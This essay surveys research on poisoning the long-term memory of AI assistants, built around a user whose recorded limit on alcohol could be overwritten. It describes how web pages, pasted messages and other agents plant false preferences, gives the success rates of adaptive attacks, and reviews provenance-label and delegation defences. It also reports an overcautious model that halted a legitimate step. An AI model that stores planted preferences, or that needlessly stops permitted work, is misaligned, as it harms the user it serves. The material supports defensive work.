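On related questions, retrieval rarely fails. When models wrote their own memories about preferences and beliefs, acting on them was the step that failed most often for five of the six models. Claude was the exception, because it stored the fewest false memories. On unrelated questions, retrieval and acting both usually fail. The software retrieved the planted memory only 3–8% of the time, and when it did, the models acted on it at most 6% of the time. These low rates offer Ana little protection, because her limit matters when she asks about dinners, parties and trips, and a false note about alcohol is relevant to all of them.

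The step that fails most often may not be the best one to defend. By the time a model could decline to act, it has only a note that looks like a genuine preference. A model that ignored more of these notes would probably also ignore more of Ana's real limits. Stricter retrieval has the same drawback, because her real limit must be retrieved when she asks about restaurants.

It is better to intervene when a preference is stored, because that is the last point at which the system still has the original text and can identify it as coming from a web page. Results also vary most at this step, which suggests that designers can improve it. Some of the difference between models came from the surrounding software. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in a setup modelled on OpenAI's products, but less in setups modelled on Anthropic's and Google's.

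Telling the model to be careful does not reliably stop it from storing false preferences. Pulipaka and colleagues added an instruction not to form memories from requests in outside content, and GPT-5.4 still stored 96.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. A version of the instruction that they improved by automated search cut the rate to zero for GPT-5.4 and 6.2% for Kimi, but an attack adapted to this defence raised Kimi's rate to 64.6%.

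Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, similarly found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and that agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test that follows planted text through many sessions, showed large differences between memory systems in how far one poisoned item spread. An assistant that saves less is therefore safer, but it will miss more of Ana's real preference changes.

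### Why a false preference is harder to reject than a false fact

A model can sometimes detect a false fact because it contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, Sakib and Das (2026) planted false information in the memory of an agent that answers multiple-choice questions. Only 82 of 1,064 answers (about 8%) changed. GPT-5.4 mini changed almost none, while Phi3-14B, an older open model, changed 34% of its answers on cybersecurity.

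A model can use general knowledge to overrule a false note that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but not a false note that Ana now drinks. This probably helps explain why the models in *Hidden in Memory* acted on so many false memories, although the two studies used different attacks, models and measures. A proper comparison would test both kinds of falsehood in the same memory system.

*Is it my preference?* (Bu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares false preferences with false praise as ways to influence an agent's choice of tool. Agents chose among ten tools for jobs such as checking the weather, while rival attacks promoted seven of the tools at once. Most attacks used flattering names or exaggerated descriptions, but one got the agent to store a false memory that its user preferred a particular tool. On average, agents chose that tool 78% of the time. With two of the four memory systems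 tested, however, GPT-5.6 Terra more often chose the tool with the most aggressive advertising.

Bu and colleagues also found that the preference had almost no effect on agents unless the memory attributed it to their own user. Agents chose the tool 93–96% of the time when it did, but only about 9% of the time when the memory correctly recorded that the preference belonged to someone else. With ten tools, 9% is roughly what chance would produce.

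### When nobody is attacking

In this experiment, even a genuine preference could be attributed to the wrong user. An agent read a post in which another agent quoted a conversation with its own user. Every post named its publisher, yet the memory systems often saved the preference as belonging to the reading agent's user. This happened with 78% of the relevant entries in Mem0, 76% in A-MEM and 99% in Hindsight. When Bu and colleagues had the systems label whose preference each entry was, Mem0 assigned 92% to its own user, and the other two assigned all of them to theirs. The systems had misunderstood who was speaking, not just worded the notes carelessly.

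The same mistake can happen without an attacker. Suppose a friend writes to Ana, "I've decided I'm fine with wine again", and Ana pastes the message into the chat to ask how to reply kindly. The text labeled as the user's now includes two people who both call themselves "I", so a memory manager may attribute the friend's decision to Ana. If she pastes in a scene from a short story she is writing, and its narrator drinks red wine with every meal, the narrator's taste could also end up in her profile.

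Bu and colleagues wrote their posts to mislead, so an ordinary pasted message may cause fewer errors, especially if Ana says her friend wrote it. But the attack worked in more than one format, including one much like a friend's pasted message. Agents that read reposted notes, written in the first person by another agent's user, chose the promoted tool 58–100% of the time, depending on the memory system.

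Other innocent remarks can also cause false updates. The simulated conversations by Hossain and colleagues included sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints, none of which should have changed the profile. A memory that favoured the newest entries accepted 41.2% of them, the channel filter 19.6% and CAPTURE 8.9%. If Ana says "Great, I'll just have a bottle of wine, then" after a third bad restaurant suggestion, she is joking, but without the rest of the conversation the remark could plausibly be stored as a preference.

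Filters that look for malicious text are little use against such accidents, because the text isn't malicious. An automated security reviewer passed even the posts that Bu and colleagues had designed as attacks, though it flagged all the posts that used an older method of planting invented memories. The friend's message would look even less suspicious. In this case, at least, the assistant could ask Ana, who pasted the message herself and knows whose decision it describes.

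## Recording where each preference came from

Ordinary software can track where a preference came from without interpreting it. The program that opens a recipe page can label the text as coming from the web. If that label stays attached to whatever the model later writes from the page, a few lines of code can block a note such as "Ana is fine with alcohol again" from being saved.

### An integrity rule from 1977

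Kenneth Biba set out this idea in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Military work on computer security had concentrated on secrecy, meaning who may read a record, and Biba turned to integrity, meaning who may change it. One of his examples is a database of transport routes. Many minor programs need to read it, but logistics programs rely on it in a national emergency, so very few programs should be able to alter it. Similarly, every feature of the assistant may need to read the alcohol limit in Ana's profile, but hardly anything should be able to change it.

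Biba gave every program and every record an integrity level. Under one of his policies, the *low-water mark*, two rules apply. Let i(p) be the level of a program p, and i(r) the level of a record r:

- p may change r only if i(r) ≤ i(p);
- when p reads r, the level of p drops to min(i(p), i(r)).

A program that has read something untrusted can therefore write only to records that are no more trusted than what it read. Biba proved that if a series of programs copies text from one record to the next, the last record can't be more trusted than the first. A defence against memory poisoning needs this property, because planted text usually reaches a profile in several steps. Biba observed that dealing with an indirect attack requires knowing both the original source of the information and the path it took.

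The best-known version of his model also forbids a trusted program from reading less trusted material, so an assistant under that rule couldn't open a recipe page. The low-water mark is more practical because the assistant can read anything and only loses the ability to change the profile based on what it read.

### How the software refuses a note about wine

For a profile, Biba's rule becomes a procedure with four steps:

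1. Label every input by channel as it arrives.
2. Give anything derived from several inputs the least trusted label among them.
3. Allow a change to the profile only if its label reaches a set level.
4. Store the label, the time and the original wording with the preference.

Suppose level 1 is for web pages and tool results, level 2 for text that Ana pasted or that a link put in her chat box, level 3 for text she typed, and level 4 for a change she confirmed on a screen that the software controls. The profile accepts level 3 and above. Ana types "Summarise this page for me", and the assistant opens a page about mushroom risotto that recommends a Barolo with it. The summary draws on her request and on the page:

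label of the summary = min(3, 1) = 1

The memory manager reads the summary and proposes the note "Ana enjoys wine pairings". The note inherits level 1 from the summary, so the software refuses it. The software would also refuse it a month later, provided the label stays with the summary in storage. The page in this case isn't malicious, but nobody has to judge that for the check to work.

The procedure fails if text can raise its own label. Xu and colleagues, who showed how summaries turn web text into apparent user history, also built a defence in which only the platform can write labels, so a page can't raise its label by including the words "confirmed by the user". They also tested a softer alternative, which describes the source in the memory's own text and leaves the model to take account of it. With one small model, attacks succeeded in 97% of invented cases with this description and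 87% without it. Asking a model to check the source was no better, because a strict version of the question blocked every legitimate task and a lenient version let through 98% of attacks.

Without any defence, attacks succeeded in 93% of the invented cases with a larger model, and in 49% of cases adapted from the AgentDojo security tests. Once software enforced the labels, no attacks succeeded, and in both sets every legitimate action that the user had confirmed still went ahead. The rule guarantees that attacks fail when the labels are right, so the tests with wrong labels are more informative. When the source was missing from 20% of records, the system still stopped every attack but completed only 81% of legitimate tasks. When 10% of records had forged confirmations, about 9% of attacks succeeded.

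Xu and colleagues check the label when an agent is about to act, and they let web-derived memories support low-risk actions such as looking something up. This works for payments and deletions but less well for Ana, because suggesting a bar requires only a search and a reply, and the suggestion could hurt her. Saving a preference to a profile should therefore count as a high-risk action.

### What to keep with each preference

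Many memory systems discard the information that the fourth step needs. A comparison in *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing system, lists Mem0 as losing a memory's source when it updates the memory, and Memobase as deleting sources. Supermemory keeps the source passage, and EmergenceMem keeps the raw conversation. A fuller record of Ana's limit might contain the following:

| Field | Entry for Ana's limit | Use |
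|---|---|---|
| Preference | Never suggest drinks or bars | The text the model reads |
| Original wording | "I'm in recovery, so please never suggest drinks or bars" | Shows whether the summary dropped a doubt or changed whose preference it is |
| Channel and level | Typed in the chat box, level 3 | Decides what may later override it |
| Time, device and session | 3 March, 20:14, phone | Lets Ana check whether she was there |
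| Stated or inferred | Stated | Stops a guess from counting as an instruction |
| Earlier entries it draws on | None | Lets the software find everything that came from a bad source |
| Entry it replaced | None | Makes a wrong change reversible |

*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a programmer prefers one testing tool to another. Its record adds the request that led to the note, a digital signature from the memory service and an expiry date. The expiry date makes sense for a tool preference but would be dangerous for Ana's limit, which shouldn't lapse just because she forgot to renew it.

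A signature proves who wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since. Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *MemLineage* that when an assistant summarises a poisoned page and saves the result, the signature is still valid because the assistant did write the note. Their system therefore also records which earlier entries influenced each new one. They tested three kinds of memory poisoning. Signatures alone stopped one of them, and adding the record of influences stopped all three. The attacks were scripted and used no live model, so the result confirms that the mechanism works as designed but is weaker evidence of how well it would work in a product.

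The field that records whether a preference was stated or inferred closes a gap in the inheritance rule. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) points out that a claim combining several well-supported facts can itself have no support. Suppose Ana types on Monday that she is choosing the wine for her sister's wedding, and on Tuesday that she can't wait for the wedding. The memory manager might combine these into "Ana is looking forward to drinking at the wedding". Both sources are at level 3, so the note inherits level 3, and the profile would accept something she never said. One remedy is to put inferred notes below the level that the profile requires. Similarly, a set of memory rules in *DyadMem* (2026), a test of long-term memory, admits a lasting preference only if someone directly stated or explicitly confirmed it and the note attributes it to the right person.

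### "Use the preferences in this file"

Ana attaches her "Food" document and types, "Use the preferences in this file." Under the inheritance rule, everything in the document is below level 3, so none of it could change her profile, which would be absurd given her request. But raising the whole document to level 3 would let anyone who can edit the document change her profile.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the extreme form of this "pure explicit delegation", in which the user lets content that an attacker can change fully determine an action. Its example is a request to complete the to-do list in a file. The paper excludes such cases from what its defence tries to prevent, which is reasonable, since an item an attacker adds to the list is literally part of what the user asked for.

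Ana's sentence can have a narrower meaning than that. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats a request such as "follow this recipe" as authorising what the recipe contains, but only within the scope that the user delegated. Ana delegated preferences about food, which covers a line about avoiding coriander but not a line in the same list telling the assistant to accept future updates from a supermarket. She also endorsed the document as it was that evening. If her partner edits it on Friday, she needs to endorse the new lines, and the software can detect the edit by storing a fingerprint of the file. She may also have meant the preferences only for that night's dinner, in which case the assistant should use them without saving them.

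The difficult line in the file is "loves natural wine". Ana may well have written it herself, perhaps years before she stopped drinking, and it falls within the subject she delegated. But a general remark about the file is weak evidence that she meant to lift a specific limit. She didn't mention the limit and may not have remembered that the file conflicted with it.

The software can settle this by showing her the exact entries it is about to save. She could accept the routine ones together, while the line about wine appears separately, next to the limit it would override. Whatever she confirms rises to level 4, and the record still names the file as the original source. Xu and colleagues similarly require any increase in trust to come from an event that the platform recorded, and they limit it to the same user, target, type of risk and scope. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM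 Agents* (2026) describes an even narrower system called PerMIT, in which each confirmation covers one exact value for one tool. Narrow confirmations are safer, but there are more of them, and people who see too many stop reading them. Xu and colleagues did not measure that fatigue.

### CaMeL, PROVISO and ProvenanceGuard

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), comes closest to Biba's rule. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't call any tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before every tool call. If Ana asks for a summary of the recipe page, the plan is to fetch the page, summarise it and show her the result. The plan has no step that saves a preference, and nothing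 on the page can add one. If she asks the assistant to work out her favourite cuisine from old emails and remember it, the plan includes a step that saves it. Because the value comes from her mailbox, the policy can block that step or require her confirmation.

He et al. tested CaMeL alongside their own defence and found that no attacks succeeded against CaMeL. Task completion fell by about 20%, and CaMeL used about five times as many tokens as an undefended agent. He et al. were arguing for a rival system, but it is fairly clear why completion fell. CaMeL writes its plan before reading the page, so the plan can't adapt to what the page contains.

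*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed rules with a small trained network that chooses between the agent's proposed action and an alternative just before the agent acts, by estimating which would turn out better. The network receives both actions, what the user and platform have authorised, and what the agent has read, each tagged with its role. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice into account B, but the invoice contains a line redirecting the money to account C. The invoice may supply the amount, but the recipient has to come from the user. By the same reasoning, a recipe page may supply a cooking time but not an entry in Ana's profile.

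On AgentDojo, 7 of 2,516 attacks (0.28%) got past PROVISO. It completed 85% of tasks under attack and 88% without one. Yan and colleagues compared it with other defences but not with an undefended agent. PROVISO chose between two complete runs of each task, and each run already used an existing defence. On their own, those two defences let through 0.20% and 0.32% of attacks and completed about 81% of tasks under attack. PROVISO therefore seems to have raised task completion under attack by about four percentage points without improving security. In another of their tests, on spotting malicious add-ons, removing the role tags changed the score by half a point, well within the margin of error. There is little evidence that PROVISO's tags for source are responsible for its success.

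ProvenanceGuard deals with honest mistakes, where nobody is attacking. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built it for cases such as an agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user wanted to request $30 from him. Before any action that changes something, it makes three checks:

- whether the chosen tool serves the task;
- whether each value that should have a source can be traced to one;
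- whether the request supports only one reasonable action.

If Ana reads the risotto page and types "Save that for next time", the last check should fail, because "that" could be the recipe or the wine. ProvenanceGuard would then block the action, and the assistant could ask her which she meant.

She and colleagues compared it with a model that judged each action in a single step, and averaged the results over 11 models. On one set of tasks, many of them underspecified, the share of bad runs that got through fell from 44.3% to 2.1%. On a set of office tasks, it fell from 32.4% to 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted fewer of the office runs that were going well, 13.0% compared with 31.2%. However, it relies on a language model to make the checks, and it accepts an earlier tool result as evidence for a value, so a sentence on a recipe page could justify the words "enjoys wine pairings".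 The check on tools might still stop the note, since summarising a page doesn't require saving a preference. But ProvenanceGuard doesn't test whether the source had any authority over Ana's preferences, which matters for a profile.

### Four kinds of integrity

Qu and colleagues argue that designers keep adding defences without defining what a secure agent would be. They propose four properties. Three concern untrusted data:

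- **Instruction integrity** requires that every action trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. An assistant that saves a preference because a web page told it to violates this.
- **Data flow integrity** requires that values in tool calls respect limits based on their source, and that the labels last from one session to the next. It also protects secrets. An assistant violates it by mentioning Ana's recovery in a booking message to a restaurant.
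- **Judgement integrity** requires that irrelevant additions to the material leave the agent's conclusion unchanged. If q is the request, d the material and δ an irrelevant addition, the judgement J must satisfy J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d).

The remaining property, *tool integrity*, requires add-on software to do only what it declares. An add-on that offers to convert recipe measurements but also secretly edits the profile would violate this property, regardless of how the text is labeled.

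In their assessment, CaMeL fully enforces instruction and data flow integrity but neither of the other two, and no system they reviewed enforces all four. Judgement is the hardest to protect with labels. Suppose Ana asks which of three restaurants would suit her, and one of them has filled its page with praise for itself. The assistant has to read the page to compare them, so the software can't keep the text from influencing the decision. The advice may be skewed even though her profile stays intact. Labels limit the damage to that one answer, because the skewed conclusion gets the same level as the page and so can't become a lasting preference.

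### When too little counts as trusted

The crudest way to apply the inheritance rule is to give a whole conversation one label. Once a single recipe page enters the conversation, everything the model writes is at level 1. If Ana then types "By the way, I've gone off coriander", the memory manager's input includes the page as well as her message. Its note about coriander is therefore also at level 1, so the software refuses a preference that she stated plainly.

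Biba wrote that the low-water mark has "rather disagreeable behavior", since a program can lose access to records it needs, and the only remedy is to restart the program. If the labels on records can drop too, everything may end up at the lowest level.

Restarting is a workable remedy for an assistant. A fresh call to the model can take only what Ana typed and write notes from that, so it would still save the coriander note. But it couldn't interpret "Yes, remember that one", because its input would leave out what she was answering.

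Xu and colleagues instead trace each claim separately, so that a note inherits its label only from the inputs that support it. When the support is unclear, they keep every candidate input and apply the lowest label. For a stated preference, the software could itself check whether the quoted words appear in a message Ana typed.

Ouyang and Hou estimate how strongly each earlier entry influenced a new one and ignore influences below a threshold. But influence can fade with each rewriting. In their example it starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% each time, reaching about 0.22 at the fifth step. A threshold of 0.3 would catch the first step and miss the fifth, so they recommend 0.1 or lower for chains of that length. A lower threshold also catches more harmless notes that a web page influenced only slightly. The survey of memory security reports the same trade-off in another setting, where heavier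 penalties for doubtful sources improved accuracy but could also exclude legitimate evidence.

Models trained to distrust tool results have a related problem. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found that these models carried out most of a task and then stopped at a step that a tool result had legitimately called for. In one case, the user had asked the agent to handle a password change from start to finish. The verification code was available through the agent's own tools, but the model stopped and asked the user for it. Training had repeatedly penalised the model for following directions in tool results and had given it few examples where following them was right.

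RAISED tries to correct this. The original model invents tasks that require guidance from a tool, solves them, and then writes attacks to insert into the tool results. A copy of the model learns to respond to the contaminated results as the original responded to the clean ones. The table shows results for one model, Gemma, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a test in which outside content may include instructions the agent must follow. SecAlign++ is a later version of the SecAlign training method.

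| Test | Training | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 84.5% | 64.0% | 39.5% |
| AgentDojo | SecAlign++ | 77.3% | 74.8% | 1.1% |
| AgentDojo | RAISED | 83.5% | 80.5% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn | None | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| AgentDyn | SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| AgentDyn | RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |

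SecAlign++ lowered the model's ordinary task completion on AgentDyn by 16 percentage points, while RAISED lowered it by less than two. Much of the harm from distrust therefore seems to come from how developers train for it, so they can avoid that harm. However, Dhouib and colleagues used only attacks written without knowledge of the defence, and earlier defences often looked strong until someone adapted an attack to them. Such training could make an assistant more useful within the limits that labels set, but it isn't a good substitute for the labels, because a 1% failure rate adds up over the many pages an assistant reads.

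### The label on a child's message

Ana's 14-year-old picks up her tablet and types "Alcohol is fine again". The software correctly gives the message level 3, as it would if Ana had typed it. Under Ouyang and Hou's design, the software could also sign the entry with Ana's key, because the program that runs the assistant holds the keys for its users. The record would then wrongly attribute the change to Ana, even though every technical detail in it was accurate.

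Even level 4 proves only that somebody pressed the button, and finer labels wouldn't show who it was. Qu and colleagues' definition of instruction integrity assumes an authenticated user and leaves another mechanism to establish who that is. Xu and colleagues likewise leave user authentication and the design of the confirmation screen to deal with anyone who tricks a user into a real confirmation.

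The record can still help Ana afterwards. If she notices the change and sees that it came from the tablet at 18:40 on Thursday, she may remember that she was at work, and she can restore the old entry. When the software accepted the message, the channel was its only evidence of who had sent it.

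## People and agents who say they speak for the user

The software can correctly label "Ana says wine bars are fine" as a message from another agent. Under the inheritance rule, it would then give the message a low level and refuse to change the profile. This is safe, but it also blocks the change when Ana did ask the travel agent to pass it on. To allow the change in that case, the assistant needs a sound reason to treat the travel agent's words as Ana's.

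### What "speaks for" means

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, worked out such reasons for networks of computers. They use *principal* for any source of statements, which can be a person, a machine, a program or a channel. Principal A *speaks for* principal B if a statement by A lets the system believe that B makes the same statement. Writing ⇒ for "speaks for", the inference rule is:

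if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s

"Says" is a technical term here. If A speaks for B and A says s, the system can proceed as though B had said s, even if B is absent and has never seen s. People need this rule as much as programs do, because they can only enter statements into a computer through some channel. When Ana types on her phone, the software attributes the words to her only because it assumes that the chat box speaks for her.

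Since the relation transfers authority, it matters who can create it. Lampson and colleagues allow this through their handoff axiom:

if B says (A ⇒ B), then A ⇒ B

If Ana states that the travel agent speaks for her, then it does. This axiom applies only when the statement comes from the person whose authority is being granted, so the travel agent's own claim to speak for Ana doesn't give it her authority. Ana gains no new power by making the grant, because she could already have made each statement herself at the agent's request. If the agent could make the grant, any program could get her authority by claiming it.

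The travel agent says that Ana says wine bars are fine, so the message is a quotation. Lampson and colleagues treat quoting as a separate operation and warn that the quoting party "could be mistaken or lying". The assistant can conclude that Ana said this only if it also accepts that the agent's quotations of Ana speak for her on this subject.

The speaks-for relation can be limited to certain subjects. In one of their examples, a principal speaks for another only in requests to read files. Ana could similarly let the travel agent speak for her only about restaurant bookings. If the agent asked for "a table for two at eight", that would count as her request, but "wine bars are fine" would not, because it would change her profile.

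The notation also distinguishes "the agent acting for Ana" from Ana herself. A restaurant's booking system can accept requests from either, while the profile accepts changes only from Ana. This would block the travel agent's update without anyone deciding whether the agent is truthful.

### The confused deputy

An agent with no rights over the profile may still be able to change it by getting the assistant to do so. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of this kind at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

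Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

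According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, Tymshare and the user, and no way to keep them apart. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only one of several sensitive files. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose which authority to use, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, which are references that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, but didn't have one.

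Ana's assistant is in the compiler's position. It can write to her profile because it has to record what she tells it. If it reads the travel agent's message and saves a new preference, it uses access it holds for Ana to carry out someone else's request. The access check passes because the assistant is allowed to write to the profile. Proving the travel agent's identity wouldn't help, because the travel agent never writes to the profile.

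*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will create many more such deputies. That seems likely, because a language model reads all its sources in one stream and is even less able than the compiler to keep their authority separate. Capabilities would help here too. While the assistant deals with the travel agent, the software could give it access to the calendar and the booking tool but not to the profile, so no wording in the message could change the profile.

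That protection ends when the restriction does, so the software would still need origin labels to stop the assistant from saving the message's contents later. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally defined what it means for a program to be free of confused-deputy attacks and related this to the integrity of information flow.

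### What a verifiable message would carry

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outside service to check that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that the person gave it the permissions it is using. The design extends OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming who has logged in, and OAuth 2.0, a standard for letting one service use another on someone's behalf. With OAuth, for example, a traveller can let a calendar service read an itinerary held by an airline.

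Ana would first log in with an identity provider and register the travel agent there. She would then sign a *delegation token*, a small piece of data that authorises the agent to act for her. It contains references to two other tokens, one about Ana and one about the agent, so nobody can attach her grant to a different agent without the mismatch showing. A complete message from the travel agent might carry these parts:

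| Part | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | The travel agent's registered ID and its maker | Another program poses as the travel agent |
| Signed grant | Ana's signature on a token naming this agent | The agent appoints itself |
| Scope | Search and book restaurants in Lisbon, up to €80 a head | The agent uses a dinner booking to justify other changes |
| Expiry | 20 June, 23:59 | The grant still works long after the trip |
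| Revocation | An address for checking whether Ana has withdrawn the grant | Ana has to wait for it to expire |

With this message, the assistant can verify that Ana authorised the agent to book dinner. It can also see that the scope does not include her profile, so the agent is not authorised to edit it.

The scope is the hardest part to write. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "arrange the restaurants", from limits on resources, such as particular databases and tools. They recommend starting with resources, because ordinary software can enforce a list of resources exactly. "Sort out the food for my trip" is easier for Ana to write, but an agent could read it as including her food preferences. South and colleagues consider such instructions too imprecise to use alone, and suggest that a language model turn them into formal rules for the user to review. They leave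 testing the translation to future work. It needs testing because a tired user could easily approve a rule that grants write access to the profile.

Lampson and colleagues suggested that an agent's authority expire after about 30 minutes unless the agent asks for renewal. That works while Ana is there, but a travel agent watching overnight for a cancelled restaurant reservation would lose its authority while she slept. They proposed a separate, always-available program to renew permissions for long jobs, but had not worked out the details. OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was away, which suits the overnight search but makes revocation more important.

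### When the travel agent passes the grant on

Suppose the travel agent hands the restaurant search to a second agent, run by a booking firm in Lisbon. If Ana had let the travel agent speak for her without limits, it could give the second agent the same unlimited authority, and she might never learn that the second agent exists. Lampson and colleagues prove from their axioms that a principal that already speaks for Ana can make the handoff statement in her name.

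With a limited grant, each step should only be able to narrow what the agent received. If scope means the set of permitted actions, then:

scope passed on = Ana's grant ∩ the travel agent's grant

expiry = the earlier of the two dates

The expiry rule comes from Lampson and colleagues, who treat a conclusion as valid only until the first of its premises expires. The scope rule follows the same reasoning. If Ana's grant covers all restaurants in Lisbon until 20 June, and the travel agent delegates Thursday's dinner to a second agent until 18 June, the second agent can book that dinner until the 18th. It can't edit the profile, because Ana's grant didn't include that.

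The travel agent could instead share its own token, but if that token works for whoever holds it, the second agent would look like the first. Longer chains are also harder to build. WorkOS, which sells login software, warns that problems begin when one agent starts a second that calls a third, and tells companies that depend on deep chains to "expect to pioneer".

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly requires a model doing a long task to have an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a model asked to book a business trip to London first proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for the user to approve. Every scope must include a time limit, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

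OpenAI requires explicit approval from the "original user or developer" for any change to the scope, even when a wider scope seems to be in the user's interest. Under this rule, a report from the Lisbon agent that "Ana has now agreed to wine bars" could not extend the travel agent's task, let alone her profile. A model also may not start sub-agents unless its instructions authorise this. If it delegates, it must ensure that all sub-agents and third parties, including any further sub-agents, keep to the same scope and obey later changes and requests to stop.

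"The same scope" is broader than necessary. An agent looking for one restaurant doesn't need the budget for a whole trip, though OpenAI does say elsewhere that a good scope minimises access. The larger weakness is that a model can tell another company's agent the limits but can't make the agent follow them. The model can withhold access to the profile, which works whether or not the other agent cooperates.

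### What companies have deployed

Agents already use OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the primary way of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. OAuth lets an assistant get permission to read Ana's calendar without learning her password. That permission establishes what the assistant may access, but not whether a sentence about wine came from her.

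Payment companies have gone further, because a shop needs evidence that a customer agreed to a purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three industry protocols:

- Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's authorisation as a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the transaction.
- The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises how agents check out.
- Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate an agent.

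All three concern purchases, and none of them is a system for editing someone's preferences.

The three-token design by South and colleagues is still a proposal, although it builds on widely used standards. Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reported that nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by midyear. In March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that the identity systems agents rely on were "still maturing".

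NIST's own work is at an early stage. In the February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to handle delegation when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone, and how to bind an agent's identity to a person's. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November. That listing still describes the demonstration project as planned. In an August blog post, NIST noted that many vendors were building registries and delegation systems for agents, and that existing ways of sharing access would suit many uses.

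The planned project would focus on companies, which can control their own agents and the systems those agents use. Booth and colleagues exclude external agents from untrusted sources from the first phase and say that later phases could cover individuals' agents. Ana's travel agent is external and works for an individual, so the first phase would exclude it for both reasons.

### Spouses, carers and secretaries

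People also speak for one another, often with less formal authorization than a program would need. Lampson and colleagues give the example of a job whose authority stays the same while the people who hold it change. If Ana lets "my secretary" manage her restaurant bookings, a new secretary can take over that power when the old one leaves, but neither is allowed to change her limit on alcohol.

A carer may type for Ana because she is ill or finds the keyboard difficult. If the carer writes down exactly what Ana says, the decision is Ana's, but the assistant still has only the carer's account of it. A spouse who writes "she'd be fine with wine now" may be making the decision for her, perhaps with good intentions. The spouse may be a good judge of Ana's wishes after years of marriage, but that doesn't give them the right to change her profile.

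Formal authority helps only if it covers the preference being changed. A power of attorney for someone's bank accounts, for example, doesn't obviously extend to their food preferences. The assistant is also badly placed to interpret a legal document photographed and pasted into the chat.

It would be better for Ana to name a helper in her settings beforehand, with a separate login and a list of what the helper may change. The record could then attribute an update to "the carer, for Ana". She could also require two people to agree to some changes, so that the assistant lifts the limit only if both she and her sister approve. Lampson and colleagues define such a pair as a joint principal, which makes a statement only when both members do.

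Many families will never set this up, and the carer will use Ana's login. Refusing all help from others would be a poor response, because someone who can't type would lose control of their own profile.

### A valid signature on a wrong report

Suppose the travel agent has valid credentials and Ana's permission to pass on changes to her food preferences. It signs the message "Ana says wine bars are fine". The signature shows which agent sent the message, but not whether the agent accurately reported what Ana said.

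She may have told the agent, "A wine bar is fine on Thursday, the clients chose it," and the agent may have lost the part about Thursday when it shortened this. It might also have picked up the idea from a restaurant's website, or mistaken a client's preference for hers, a kind of error that the memory systems tested by Bu and colleagues often made. In each case, the resulting preference change would carry the same valid signature.

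More agents in the chain mean more chances to misreport the preference. If each one independently reports a preference correctly 95% of the time, a report that passes through three of them is right about 86% of the time (0.95³). Signatures from all three would show who handled the message, which would help Ana trace a mistake but wouldn't prevent it.

Better records would at least separate the user's words from the agent's interpretation. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions asked for "clear differentiation between human intent and agent execution". The field for the original wording in a preference record could do this, but if the agent supplies the copy, it is only the agent's account of what the user wrote.

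A stronger solution, based on Google's payment mandates, is for Ana to sign the change herself. Her phone would show her the exact entry, such as "Wine bars are fine in all future suggestions", and she would sign that text. The agent would only deliver it. If the agent changed "on Thursday" to "in all future suggestions", the signature would no longer match, so the assistant wouldn't have to rely on the agent's honesty or its understanding of what Ana meant. Lampson and colleagues similarly noted that a system can fetch a signed message from untrusted storage and still be confident about who signed it.

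A signed change should also work only once. Otherwise, if Ana lifted her limit for her sister's wedding and restored it the next day, an agent could resend the old approval and lift the limit again. *Provable Authority* describes how Lan and colleagues added single-use approvals to Google's protocol to reduce this kind of replay.

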